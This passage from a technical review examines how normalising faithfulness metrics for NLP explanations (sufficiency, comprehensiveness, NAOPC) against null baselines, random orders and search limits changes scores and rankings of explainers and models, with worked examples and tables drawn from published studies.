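| Full text (logits of 5 and 3) | 0.9933 | 0.9526 |
| Rationale removed (3 and 1) | 0.9526 | 0.7311 |
| Empty text (1 and −1) | 0.7311 | 0.2689 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The rationales are equally good, and the only asymmetry is the bias. Normalisation shrinks the gap from more than fivefold to twofold, but "refutes" still scores higher. On the logit scale, both rationales would score 0.50. A gap that remains after normalisation could therefore still come from bias, and repeating the calculation with logits would be a useful check on the Movie and MultiRC results.

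Normalisation also corrected the trend of weaker models showing better sufficiency. In the invented review example, the weak model's score drops from 0.93 to 0.42 and the strong model's from 0.86 to 0.71. Logistic regression on SST was an exception and still had very high normalised scores. Its class probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7, which made its null differences small and its ratios unstable.

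### Accuracy and changes during training

A rationale with a high normalised score can still lead the model to a wrong answer, because the prediction that the selected words preserve may itself be wrong. Carton and his co-authors measured RoBERTa's accuracy on the highlighted words alone. On MultiRC, accuracy was higher than on the full texts, even though the rationales' raw sufficiency was only about 0.85. On SST, raw sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. Normalised sufficiency was higher on SST than on MultiRC, so it would have predicted the wrong order for these changes in accuracy.

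They also followed RoBERTa through training. Its accuracy stabilised after one epoch (one pass through the training data), but normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing, most visibly for sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness did not peak at the same time as accuracy. Most of the changes were modest, but Carton and his co-authors warn that these differences could determine the outcome of a close comparison between two models or two explainers.

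We can't expect normalisation to remove these fluctuations, because $f(\varnothing)$ can change between epochs as well as between random seeds. Model comparisons should therefore use scores from several checkpoints or training runs of each model.

The common scale makes it possible to study what a rationale contains. Carton and his co-authors deleted random words from each rationale in steps of 5 per cent and plotted both normalised scores. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains words that the model doesn't need, and comprehensiveness helps show why. Comprehensiveness falls quickly if the words duplicate one another, because any word returned to the rest of the text restores the prediction, and slowly if they are irrelevant. Rationales in the three single-text datasets were redundant. Those in E-SNLI and MultiRC contained words that are useful only together, such as "sits" in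 one sentence and "laying" in the other.

### Adoption in text classification

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) adopted both formulas to compare rationales on four datasets. Its method runs several explainers on each text and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's output most. The datasets have two, three or four classes, and their average text lengths range from 18 to 363 words. An uninformative output might be near 0.50 with two classes and 0.25 with four, so raw scores would have different starting points, while normalised scores have the same zero on all four datasets.

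Their rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of every fixed explainer on all four datasets, and significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. The comprehensiveness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects rationales by almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, and dividing by the null difference does not remove that advantage. The sufficiency result is more convincing because it comes from a different edit to the text.

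Chrysostomou and Aletras also used a different blank input, a sequence of zeros, whereas Carton and his co-authors deleted the words. A model can give different outputs on these two inputs, so NormSuff values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) kept the zero sequence but, instead of removing whole words, randomly removed parts of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's attribution, and soft comprehensiveness removes each number with that probability. With the earlier attributions for "you are an idiot", soft sufficiency keeps about 70 per cent of the numbers for "idiot", 10 per cent for "you" and none for "an". Zhao and Aletras call the normalised scores Soft-NS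 and Soft-NC.

To test the metrics, they measured how often each one scored an explainer's attribution above a random attribution for the same text.

| Metric | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Normalising did not contribute to this improvement. Both attributions in a pair share a text and a model, so a positive null difference can't change which one scores better. Normalising did make average scores easier to compare across tasks. Three of the four results are below 0.5, the level expected by chance. Some of the explainers may have done worse than random, but clipping could also contribute, because two explanations with the same clipped score are tied and a tie counts against the metric.

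The soft metrics can also reward a blank map, even after normalisation. Suppose an explainer gives every word an attribution of 1. Soft sufficiency then keeps the whole text, so Soft-NS is 1. Soft comprehensiveness removes the whole text, so the output falls by the full null difference and Soft-NC is also 1. The map gets the best possible score on both metrics even though it does not rank the words. The formulas do assign 0 to a map of all zeros.

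### Comparing models in different languages

The case for normalising is stronger when comparing models, because each model has its own output on an empty text. Zhao and Aletras (2024) give this reason for using the formulas in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They compared two multilingual models with ten monolingual ones on 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, using five explainers.

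They then divided every score by the score of a random attribution, so that a value above 1 means better than random. For comprehensiveness on a single text, this second division cancels the first:

$$\frac{\text{NormComp}(E)}{\text{NormComp}(\text{random})} = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus E)}{f(x) - f(x \setminus \text{random})}.$$

The empty text no longer appears. If the code divides averages instead of individual scores, null differences still affect how much each text counts. For sufficiency, $f(\varnothing)$ remains in both the numerator and the denominator, so the choice of blank still matters.

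Hard and soft removal gave quite different results. In French, comprehensiveness with hard removal was 1.510 for the monolingual RoBERTa and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R. With soft removal, the scores were 1.095 and 1.099. Zhao and Aletras conclude that explanations tend to be less faithful for larger multilingual models, but they base this conclusion on the hard metrics.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

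In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) applied the soft scores to models that generate text, testing a new explainer, also called Noiser, on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They added Soft-NS and Soft-NC together, which makes sense only because both are shares of the same null difference. They then reported the logarithm of the ratio of each explainer's total to that of a random attribution. On a set of factual prompts, Noiser averaged 1.81 and the next best explainer 0.59. If the logarithm is natural, these are about 6 and 1.8 times the random score.

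Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that such comparisons are flawed because an explainer with larger average attributions keeps more of the text under soft sufficiency and removes more of it under soft comprehensiveness. On film reviews, a random attribution kept an average of 80 words and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. The random attribution scored better even though both scores were relative to the same empty input.

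They solve this by raising all of an explainer's attributions to some power, chosen so that the mean attribution equals a fixed target, and repeating the test for a range of targets. Every explainer then keeps the same expected number of words. With this control, random attribution had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models they tested. A constant map with values below 1 no longer benefits from the size of its values, since the adjustment gives it the same mean as every other map. The *Noiser* comparison used the original soft metrics, so differences in average attribution could explain part of Noiser's lead.

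Other recent papers have not adopted the null difference, even for comparisons between models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), reports plain differences in probability for four models and notes that "high" and "low" sufficiency are vague in absolute terms. Human rationales had a positive average difference for BERT and a negative one for ModernBERT, so ModernBERT was on average more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Kamp and colleagues suggest that BERT relies more on the surrounding words. The two models' outputs on an empty text would help show how large these differences are relative to the effect of the full text.

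*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) also uses plain differences to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the model's explanations. Removing layers could also change the model's output on an empty text, and a plain difference would mix that change with the effect on the explanations.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by $f(x)$ instead of the null difference. This amounts to assuming the model would give the class a probability of 0 on an empty text. For the friendly comment, selecting every word then scores only 0.03, while NormComp is 1. With this divisor, a selection of words from that comment can score well only if the remaining words point towards "attack".

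### Selections that do worse than an empty one

Carton and his co-authors justify the null difference by assuming that no rationale should be much less sufficient than an empty one, or much more comprehensive than the full text. Misleading words can break both assumptions. Huang and Chan give the example of a negative film review containing "very little positive", in which several explainers selected "positive" without the words that reverse its meaning.

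Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on that review, 0.50 on an empty text and 0.05 on the word "positive" alone. Another explainer selects only "the", for which the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50.

| Selected word | Sufficiency | NormSuff, unclipped | NormSuff, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0 |
| "the" | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

An empty selection also has a sufficiency of 0.55, so "positive" does much worse than no words. Clipping hides this by giving a word that reverses the prediction the same score as a word that does nothing. It also raises averages. An explainer that scores 1 on one review and −1 on the next has an unclipped mean of 0 and a clipped mean of 0.50.

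The same review violates the assumption about comprehensiveness. If an explainer selects every word except "positive", removing those words lowers the probability by 0.90, which is twice the null difference, so NormComp is 2 before clipping and 1 after.

A negative NormSuff doesn't prove that the explainer made a mistake. The word "positive" may well influence the model in its original context, but the sufficiency test removes that context. The negative score is still useful to someone reading the explanation, because it shows that the selected words are misleading on their own.

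One of the human rationales that Carton and his co-authors print probably breaks the assumption too. A FEVER text describes the album *No Way Out*, and the claim is that the album came out in 1997. The highlighted evidence includes the release date but not the album's title. The rationale's sufficiency is 0.005, so the model's probability for its predicted class falls by 0.995, to 0.005 or less, when the input is reduced to this evidence. If the model gives that class a probability of even 0.30 on an empty text, the unclipped NormSuff is about −0.42.

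Huang and Chan's results show that this can happen across a whole dataset. They measure how far the model's distribution over next words moves when the input is partly masked, and divide by how far it moves when the input is all zeros. They don't clip the resulting Soft-NC score at 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, every explainer scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on one of the two models, and a random attribution scored 1.89. Partly masking the text therefore moved the output further than fully masking it, even when the masking was random. Clipping at 1 would have hidden most of the differences between explainers, along with the evidence that the all-zero input doesn't produce the largest possible change.

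Carton and his co-authors report that clipping makes little practical difference, but they show only a comparison of their raw metrics with ERASER's. That comparison tests the clipping applied when a selection scores higher than the full text, not the later clipping of normalised scores at 0 and 1. It also uses human rationales, and an automatic explainer may select misleading words more often than a person does. An evaluator can check whether clipping matters by reporting the unclipped mean alongside the clipped one, with the share of texts clipped at each end.

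## Checking whether normalisation changes the ranking

Subtracting a null score often has no effect on which explainer comes out ahead. Suppose an evaluator tests explainers A and B on the same model and the same $m$ examples. Let $S_i(A)$ be A's score on example $i$ and $n_i$ the null score on that example. The gap between the two corrected averages is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S_i(A) - n_i\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S_i(B) - n_i\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S_i(A) - S_i(B)\big].$$

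The null scores cancel as long as A and B have the same one on each example, even if it varies between examples. A paired significance test uses only the differences $S_i(A) - S_i(B)$, so subtracting the null scores doesn't change its result. Dividing every score by the same positive number changes the size of the gaps but not the order.

Scores published in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) can illustrate this. Zhou and Shah tested five explainers on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They also scored a random ordering and an ordering found by searching for the best score. The last two columns below are calculated from their average scores, with the search result as the upper limit.

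| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Minus random | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.522 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.464 | 0.89 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.394 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.307 | 0.59 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.291 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.109 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0 | 0 |

The explainers rank in the same order in all three columns, but the ratios between their scores differ. The gradient's raw score is nearly half of LIME's, while its gain over a random ordering is less than a quarter of LIME's. A claim that one explainer is "twice as faithful" as another therefore depends on the null score, even when the ranking stays the same.

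### Comparisons in which the null score does not cancel

If A's score comes from one model and B's from another, their null scores differ, and subtracting them changes the gap between A and B by that difference. The same applies to comparisons between classes, such as the two kinds of FEVER claim in the previous section, and between datasets.

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT models on one dataset and tested their explanations on that dataset and two others. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar data, but many scores went up. The table shows the normalised comprehensiveness of DeepLift for a model trained on IMDB film reviews.

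| Test data | DeepLift | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| SST | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Yelp | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

DeepLift's score is lowest on IMDB, but its lead over a random ordering is largest there. For a model trained on Yelp, DeepLift scored 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, but it beat the random ordering by 0.04 each time, so subtraction removes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data. In other cases an increase remains after subtraction. With a model trained on SST, attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat the random ordering by 0.20 on SST and by 0.31 on IMDB.

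These scores were already normalised by the output on an empty input, but the score for a random ordering still varied from 0.16 to 0.27. Unlike the null difference, a random ordering's score also reflects how much the output falls when the evaluator removes only some of the words, regardless of which ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading and recommend comparing scores with those of a random ordering.

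Developers can also raise a model's null score on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests a procedure for gaming ERASER's two metrics. On one dataset, it raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. But the comprehensiveness of a random ordering also rose, from 0.05 to 0.65. LIME's lead over random therefore shrank from 0.11 to 0.01, yet a comparison of raw scores would have favoured the manipulated model.

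The null scores also fail to cancel if each explainer has its own, which can happen by accident when the evaluator draws new random orders for each explainer. Suppose explainer A leads explainer B by 0.02 on an image, and the scores of random orders have a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten orders for A and ten others for B, the difference between the two baselines has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so subtraction reverses the ranking on that image about a third of the time. Averaging over many images reduces the problem, and using the same orders for both explainers removes it. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, averages AOPC over several random permutations. An evaluator can use the same set of permutations for every explainer on a given document.

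Some evaluators choose a null specific to each explainer. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels lowered a classifier's output quickly at first, partly because isolated masked pixels make an image unlike the training data. For a fairer comparison with Grad-CAM, it added a random masking scheme that uses the Grad-CAM map as a reference. Subtracting a matched null from each explainer's score can change the ranking, because this favours explainers with weak nulls.

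*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) subtracts the score of an explanation with its feature ranking reversed from the explanation's original score. Suppose explanation A scores 0.70 and its reverse 0.40, while explanation B scores 0.65 and its reverse 0.20. A ranks higher on the original score, but B ranks higher after subtraction, with 0.45 compared with 0.30.

They tested how often such reversals happen on two small tabular datasets, Avila and Glass, by scoring every possible ranking of the features. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It was 0.70 on Avila, where 85 per cent of pairs kept their order, and 0.74 on Glass. Subtracting the average score of random explanations took more than six draws to reach the same correlations. Using the same draws for every explanation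 would have given a correlation of exactly 1, so these lower correlations must come from using different draws for different explanations.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues treat preserving the original order as a requirement and the reversals as a drawback of their method. The method's advantage is that it needs only one extra evaluation to indicate whether an explanation is better than average. For AOPC, though, subtracting the reversed ranking's score gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This is a metric in its own right, like insertion minus deletion, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) reports a similar one.

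Two further operations can change the ranking even when the explainers have the same null scores. Dividing the scores on each example by that example's range keeps the explainers in the same order on that example, but it weights the examples differently in the average, which can reverse the overall ranking. Clipping negative scores to 0 can also reverse it. If A's normalised scores on two texts are 1.0 and −0.6 and B's are 0.4 and 0.1, B has the higher mean, 0.25 compared with 0.20. Clipping raises A's mean to 0.50 and leaves B's unchanged.

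### Four small models with different AOPC limits

Subtracting a null score corrects only one end of the scale when comparing models, because the highest score an explainer can reach also varies between them. Edin and colleagues show this with four models simple enough to work out by hand. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and returns 1. Removing an input sets it to 0. In the table, "or" gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and "and" gives 1 only if both are.

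| Model | Output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ | $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so the correct attributions are the weights. On $f_1$, removing the features from most to least important lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. On $f_2$, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property, but argue that evaluators should measure it separately, with entropy.

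Interactions between features also change the limits. In $f_3$, removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ remains, so every order starts with a drop of 0. In $f_4$, removing $x_1$ alone causes a drop of 0.7. The best order on $f_3$ therefore scores 0.60, lower than the worst order on $f_4$.

### Normalised AOPC and the search for the limits

Normalised AOPC (NAOPC) places each score between the lowest and highest that any order can reach on the same model and input:

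$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The best possible comprehensiveness is then 1 and the best possible sufficiency is 0, so perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ get the same normalised comprehensiveness.

Equation 8 in Edin and colleagues' paper misprints this formula, with $\text{AOPC}_{\max}$ in place of $\text{AOPC}_{\min}$ in the numerator. Algorithm 1 subtracts the minimum, as above. Both the first version, from August 2024, and the version published in July 2025 have this mismatch. The printed equation gives scores exactly 1 lower, so the rankings are the same, but the scale runs from −1 to 0 and perfect comprehensiveness gets 0. The paper's reported scores are positive, which suggests that the experiments used the algorithm.

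An exhaustive search for the limits tries every order of removing the features. With $N$ features there are $N!$ orders, or about 479 million for a text of 12 tokens, and Edin and colleagues say this takes $N!$ forward passes (runs of the model). A program that stores the outputs needs far fewer, because the model's output depends only on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. A 12-token text has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different inputs to run. The program can then find the best order for each set of removed features from the best orders for sets with one feature fewer. A 20-token text takes about a million forward passes, and each further token doubles the number.

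For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which Zhou and Shah had used to find the best ordering. To find the upper limit, the program does the following:

1. It starts with an empty order and tries each feature as the first to remove.
2. It adds up the drops in output so far and keeps the $B$ partial orders with the highest totals. $B$ is the beam size.
3. It extends each of these by every feature not yet removed and again keeps the best $B$.
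4. When no features remain, it divides the highest total by $N$.

The search for the lower limit keeps the lowest totals instead. Together the two searches take about $B \times N^2$ forward passes, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With a beam size of 5, a text of 100 tokens needs about 50,000 passes. Edin and colleagues report that this took about a minute for BERT on an A100 GPU, and that a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits do not depend on the explainer, so an evaluator can compute them once for each model and text and reuse them.

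A small beam can miss the true limit when features matter only in combination. On $f_3$ with a beam size of 1, none of the four possible first removals changes the output, so the program has to break a tie. If it picks $x_3$, the best second step is $x_4$, which brings the drop to 0.3. The finished order scores 0.40, while the true upper limit is 0.60. An explainer that found the best order would then get a normalised score of about 3.7. Every order the search returns is a real removal order, so search errors can only make the range too narrow.

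Edin and colleagues choose the beam size by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stay stable twice in a row. A beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News, a set of news articles, needed 1,000. Its texts have a median of 37 words, so length doesn't explain the difference. Edin and colleagues suspect that the models respond to groups of words that must be removed together, as in $f_3$, but they have not tested this. For a text with 37 features, a beam size of 1,000 requires about 1.4 million forward passes.

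The upper limit for comprehensiveness and the lower limit for sufficiency may also require different explanations. Zhou and Shah's search found orderings that beat all five explainers on both metrics, which suggests that a single ordering can be close to optimal for both. This is impossible on $f_3$, where perfect comprehensiveness requires ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. With that ranking, the sufficiency test removes $x_3$ and $x_4$ first and gives 0.40, while the best possible sufficiency is 0.325. An explainer can therefore fall short of one limit on $f_3$ because it reached the other.

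### What normalising did to rankings of models and explainers

Edin and colleagues used an exhaustive search to find the limits of AOPC on 339 short Yelp reviews. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be nearly the best possible score for the RoBERTa model but a poor one for the BERT model.

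They then applied eight explainers to twelve public models and five datasets and compared the rankings before and after normalisation. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means no pair changed order.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, models | Comprehensiveness, explainers | Sufficiency, models | Sufficiency, explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
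| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

For sufficiency on Yelp, a correlation of 0.47 means that about one pair of models in four switched places, while 0.97 means that fewer than one pair of explainers in fifty did. Edin and colleagues say that model rankings changed more than explainer rankings on every dataset. Most of the table supports this, but explainer rankings changed more for sufficiency on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and the two figures for comprehensiveness on SST-2 are almost equal. The SNLI figures for models are imprecise because only three models were trained on that dataset, leaving three pairs to compare for each explainer.

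Normalisation cannot change the order of explainers on a single text, because they share the same model and limits. The correlations for explainers are below 1, so the switches must come from averaging across texts, where dividing by each text's range gives more weight to texts with narrow ranges. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising for every comparison except one that only ranks explainers on the same model, but say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out a need for it there too. The correlation of 0.81 on SNLI supports their caution, since nearly one in ten pairs of explainers switched places.

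Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues attribute this to long texts containing many words the model ignores. Suppose a linear model uses only two words and gives each a weight of 0.5. In a text of four words, AOPC can range from 0.375 to 0.875. In a text of 100 words, it can range from 0.015 to 0.995, so the raw score is already close to the normalised one.

The paper lists eleven earlier studies that compared AOPC between models and says that their findings may be misleading. Several of these studies proposed training methods or model designs meant to make explanations more faithful. If a new training method makes a model rely on fewer words, as $f_2$ does compared with $f_1$, its AOPC can improve even if the explanations are no more faithful. This is a reason to recheck the studies, though their conclusions may still be right. The list also includes the out-of-domain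 study by Chrysostomou and Aletras, even though that study recommends comparing results with those from a random ordering.

### Where a random order falls between the limits

NAOPC fixes the two ends of the scale but does not use a null explanation. The paper doesn't give the score of a random order for the four small models, but it follows from their formulas. After $i$ removals in random order, the missing features are a random set of size $i$. The expected AOPC is therefore the average drop over all sets of size $i$, averaged over $i$ from 1 to $N$.

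In a linear model, removing $i$ of $N$ features at random takes away $i/N$ of the total on average. If $T$ is the drop when all the features are gone, the expected AOPC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i}{N}\,T = \frac{N+1}{2N}\,T.$$

With four features and a total of 1, this is 5/8, or 0.625, for both $f_1$ and $f_2$. The weights don't matter.

For $f_3$, a pair stops contributing only when both of its features are missing. The probability of this is 0 after one removal, 1/6 after two, 1/2 after three and 1 after four. The average is about 0.417 for both pairs, whose weights add up to 1. For $f_4$, a pair stops contributing as soon as one of its features is missing. The probabilities are 1/2, 5/6, 1 and 1, with an average of about 0.833.

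| Model | Lowest | Random order | Highest | Highest minus random | Random order's NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.183 | 0.33 |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.092 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the null score does not make scores comparable between the models. A perfect explainer gains 0.125 over a random order on $f_1$ and 0.275 on $f_2$, although the null score is the same for both. The difference is entirely due to the maximum achievable score being further above the null score on $f_2$.

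Scaling comprehensiveness between the worst and best orders gives a perfect explainer a score of 1 on every model, but it gives a random order 0.33 on $f_3$ and 0.67 on $f_4$. The random order would look twice as comprehensive on $f_4$ as on $f_3$. It would look worse on sufficiency on $f_4$, because it has the same two normalised scores on that metric and lower is better. A normalised comprehensiveness score of 0.50 is therefore chance on a linear model, better than chance on $f_3$ and worse than chance on $f_4$.

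An alternative is to scale scores so that a random order gets 0 and the best order gets 1. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends both comparators for perturbation tests, using a random order to represent an uninformative explanation and a brute-force search to find the best case. On this scale, a perfect explainer scores 1 on all four models, but the worst order no longer has a fixed score. It gets −1 on the two linear models, −0.5 on $f_3$ and −2 on $f_4$. Shifting and stretching a scale can fix only two points, so an evaluator has to choose which two to fix.

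The choice of normalisation can change which model appears to have the better explanations. Suppose an explainer ranks the features of $f_1$ in the order $x_4, x_1, x_3, x_2$ and those of $f_4$ in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$. Neither ranking is the best possible.

| Score | $f_1$ | $f_4$ | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | 0.675 | 0.850 | $f_4$ |
| Minus random | 0.050 | 0.017 | $f_1$ |
| Worst to best (NAOPC) | 0.70 | 0.73 | $f_4$ |
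| Random to best | 0.40 | 0.18 | $f_1$ |

Scaling from random to best is suited to measuring how much information an explainer captures about a model, because a random order scores zero. NAOPC measures how close a ranking comes to the best possible one, relative to the full range of scores.

This affects how to read one of the main results in Edin and colleagues' paper. On Yelp, the explainer DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's internal processing fits the explainers' assumptions less well, for instance that features act independently. But their eight explainers don't include a random ordering. If a random order scored 0.60 on the BERT model and 0.30 on the RoBERTa model, DecompX would close 38 per cent of the gap between random and best on the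 first and 20 per cent on the second. If the two random scores were 0.67 and 0.33, as on $f_4$ and $f_3$, the figures would be 24 and 16 per cent, and most of the apparent difference between the models would disappear. Scoring a few dozen random orders per text would settle this, using a small fraction of the compute needed for the beam search.

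## Averaging normalised scores over examples

An evaluator who normalises scores over many examples can divide before or after averaging. Let $g_i$ be an explainer's score on example $i$ minus the null score, and let $d_i$ be the distance from the null score to the upper limit. For sufficiency, $d_i$ is the null difference. The two possible averages are

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{g_i}{d_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

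They can rank explainers differently, even on a single model. For example, the null difference might be 0.90 on one text and 0.02 on another.

| Explainer | Recovered on text 1 (of 0.90) | Recovered on text 2 (of 0.02) | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

B has the higher mean of ratios because recovering 0.02 on the second text gives it a perfect score of 1. A has the higher ratio of means because it leads by 0.20 on the first text and trails by only 0.02 on the second.

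Dividing by 0.02 also multiplies errors by 50, so an error of 0.01 in the model's output shifts the ratio by 0.50 on the second text but by only 0.01 on the first.

### What each average measures

The mean of ratios is the share of a text's effect that the explainer recovers, averaged over texts. It suits a user who reads explanations one at a time and cares about each text equally. The ratio of means is the share that the explainer recovers of the texts' total effect on the model's output. It suits an auditor who wants to know what drives the model's predictions overall. On a single model, it also ranks explainers in the same order as their raw averages, because the denominator is the same for every explainer.

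Researchers who measure citations argued about the same choice in 2010. A centre at Leiden University rated research groups by dividing their total citations by the total expected for papers of the same field and year. In *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010), Waltman, van Eck and colleagues at the centre recommended averaging each paper's ratio instead. They show that the ratio of totals is a weighted mean of the individual ratios, with weights proportional to the denominators. In the example above, the first text gets 98 per cent of the weight and the second 2 per cent.

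Their argument for equal weights is that a paper shouldn't count for more just because its field cites more. In their example, dividing all actual and expected citations in one subfield by four reverses the order of two research groups under the ratio of totals, even though neither group's performance relative to its field has changed. The mean of ratios stays the same. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) defended the older formula, which treats a group's papers as a single body of work.

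The case for equal weights is weaker for explanations. If a model is just less confident about one class, its smaller null differences for that class resemble a change of units. But a null difference of 0.02 often means that the text hardly affected the output, so there was little to explain. Waltman and colleagues themselves accept the ratio of totals where the total is meaningful. For example, the European Union's income per person is its total income divided by its total population, not the average of the countries' figures.

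### How much one small denominator can matter

In a companion paper on real citation data, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) list the 15 papers of one research group. One recent paper had 5 citations where 0.45 were expected, so its ratio was 11, the highest in the group and above the 5.9 of a paper with 21 citations. From the listed figures, the group's mean of ratios is 3.08 and its ratio of totals is 1.72. Without the recent paper, these would be 2.51 and 1.64.

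The two averages correlated at 0.98 across 365 large universities but at 0.85 across 158 research groups with about 130 papers each. Many explanation benchmarks use a few hundred examples or fewer, so their sample sizes are closer to those of the research groups.

Research on circuits, subsets of a model's internal components that carry out a task, has produced more extreme cases. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the measured faithfulness of a well-known circuit depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and the paper warns that a good average can come from very high and very low scores offsetting each other. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the unfaithfulness score for one example was 0.267 with a small circuit but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The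 paper suggests very small denominators as a plausible cause. A single score of 80 adds 0.80 to the mean of 100 examples.

### Zero and negative null differences

The null difference is zero or negative when the model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the full one. This can happen often if the model has a strong default. The comment classifier gives "no attack" a probability of 0.95 on an empty text, so every comment it labels "no attack" with a probability between 0.50 and 0.95 has a negative null difference. These comments contain something suspicious and may be the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

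Suppose the model gives such a comment 0.93. Explainer A selects a suspicious word that gets 0.80 on its own, and explainer B selects words that get 0.93. Subtracting the empty text's score leaves −0.15 for A and −0.02 for B. Dividing by the null difference of −0.02 gives 7.5 for A and 1 for B, so the worse selection gets the higher normalised score.

On one multiple-choice question in *Query Circuits* (2025), the full model scored 0.17, the null 0.39 and the circuit 0.09. The circuit did worse than both, but its normalised score was 1.32. *Query Circuits* switches to a score based on the circuit's distance from the full model's output, which gives 0.68 here. The published values match 1 minus the absolute difference between the normalised score and 1, with negative results set to 0. The new score removes the extreme values, but a small denominator still magnifies errors within the remaining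 range.

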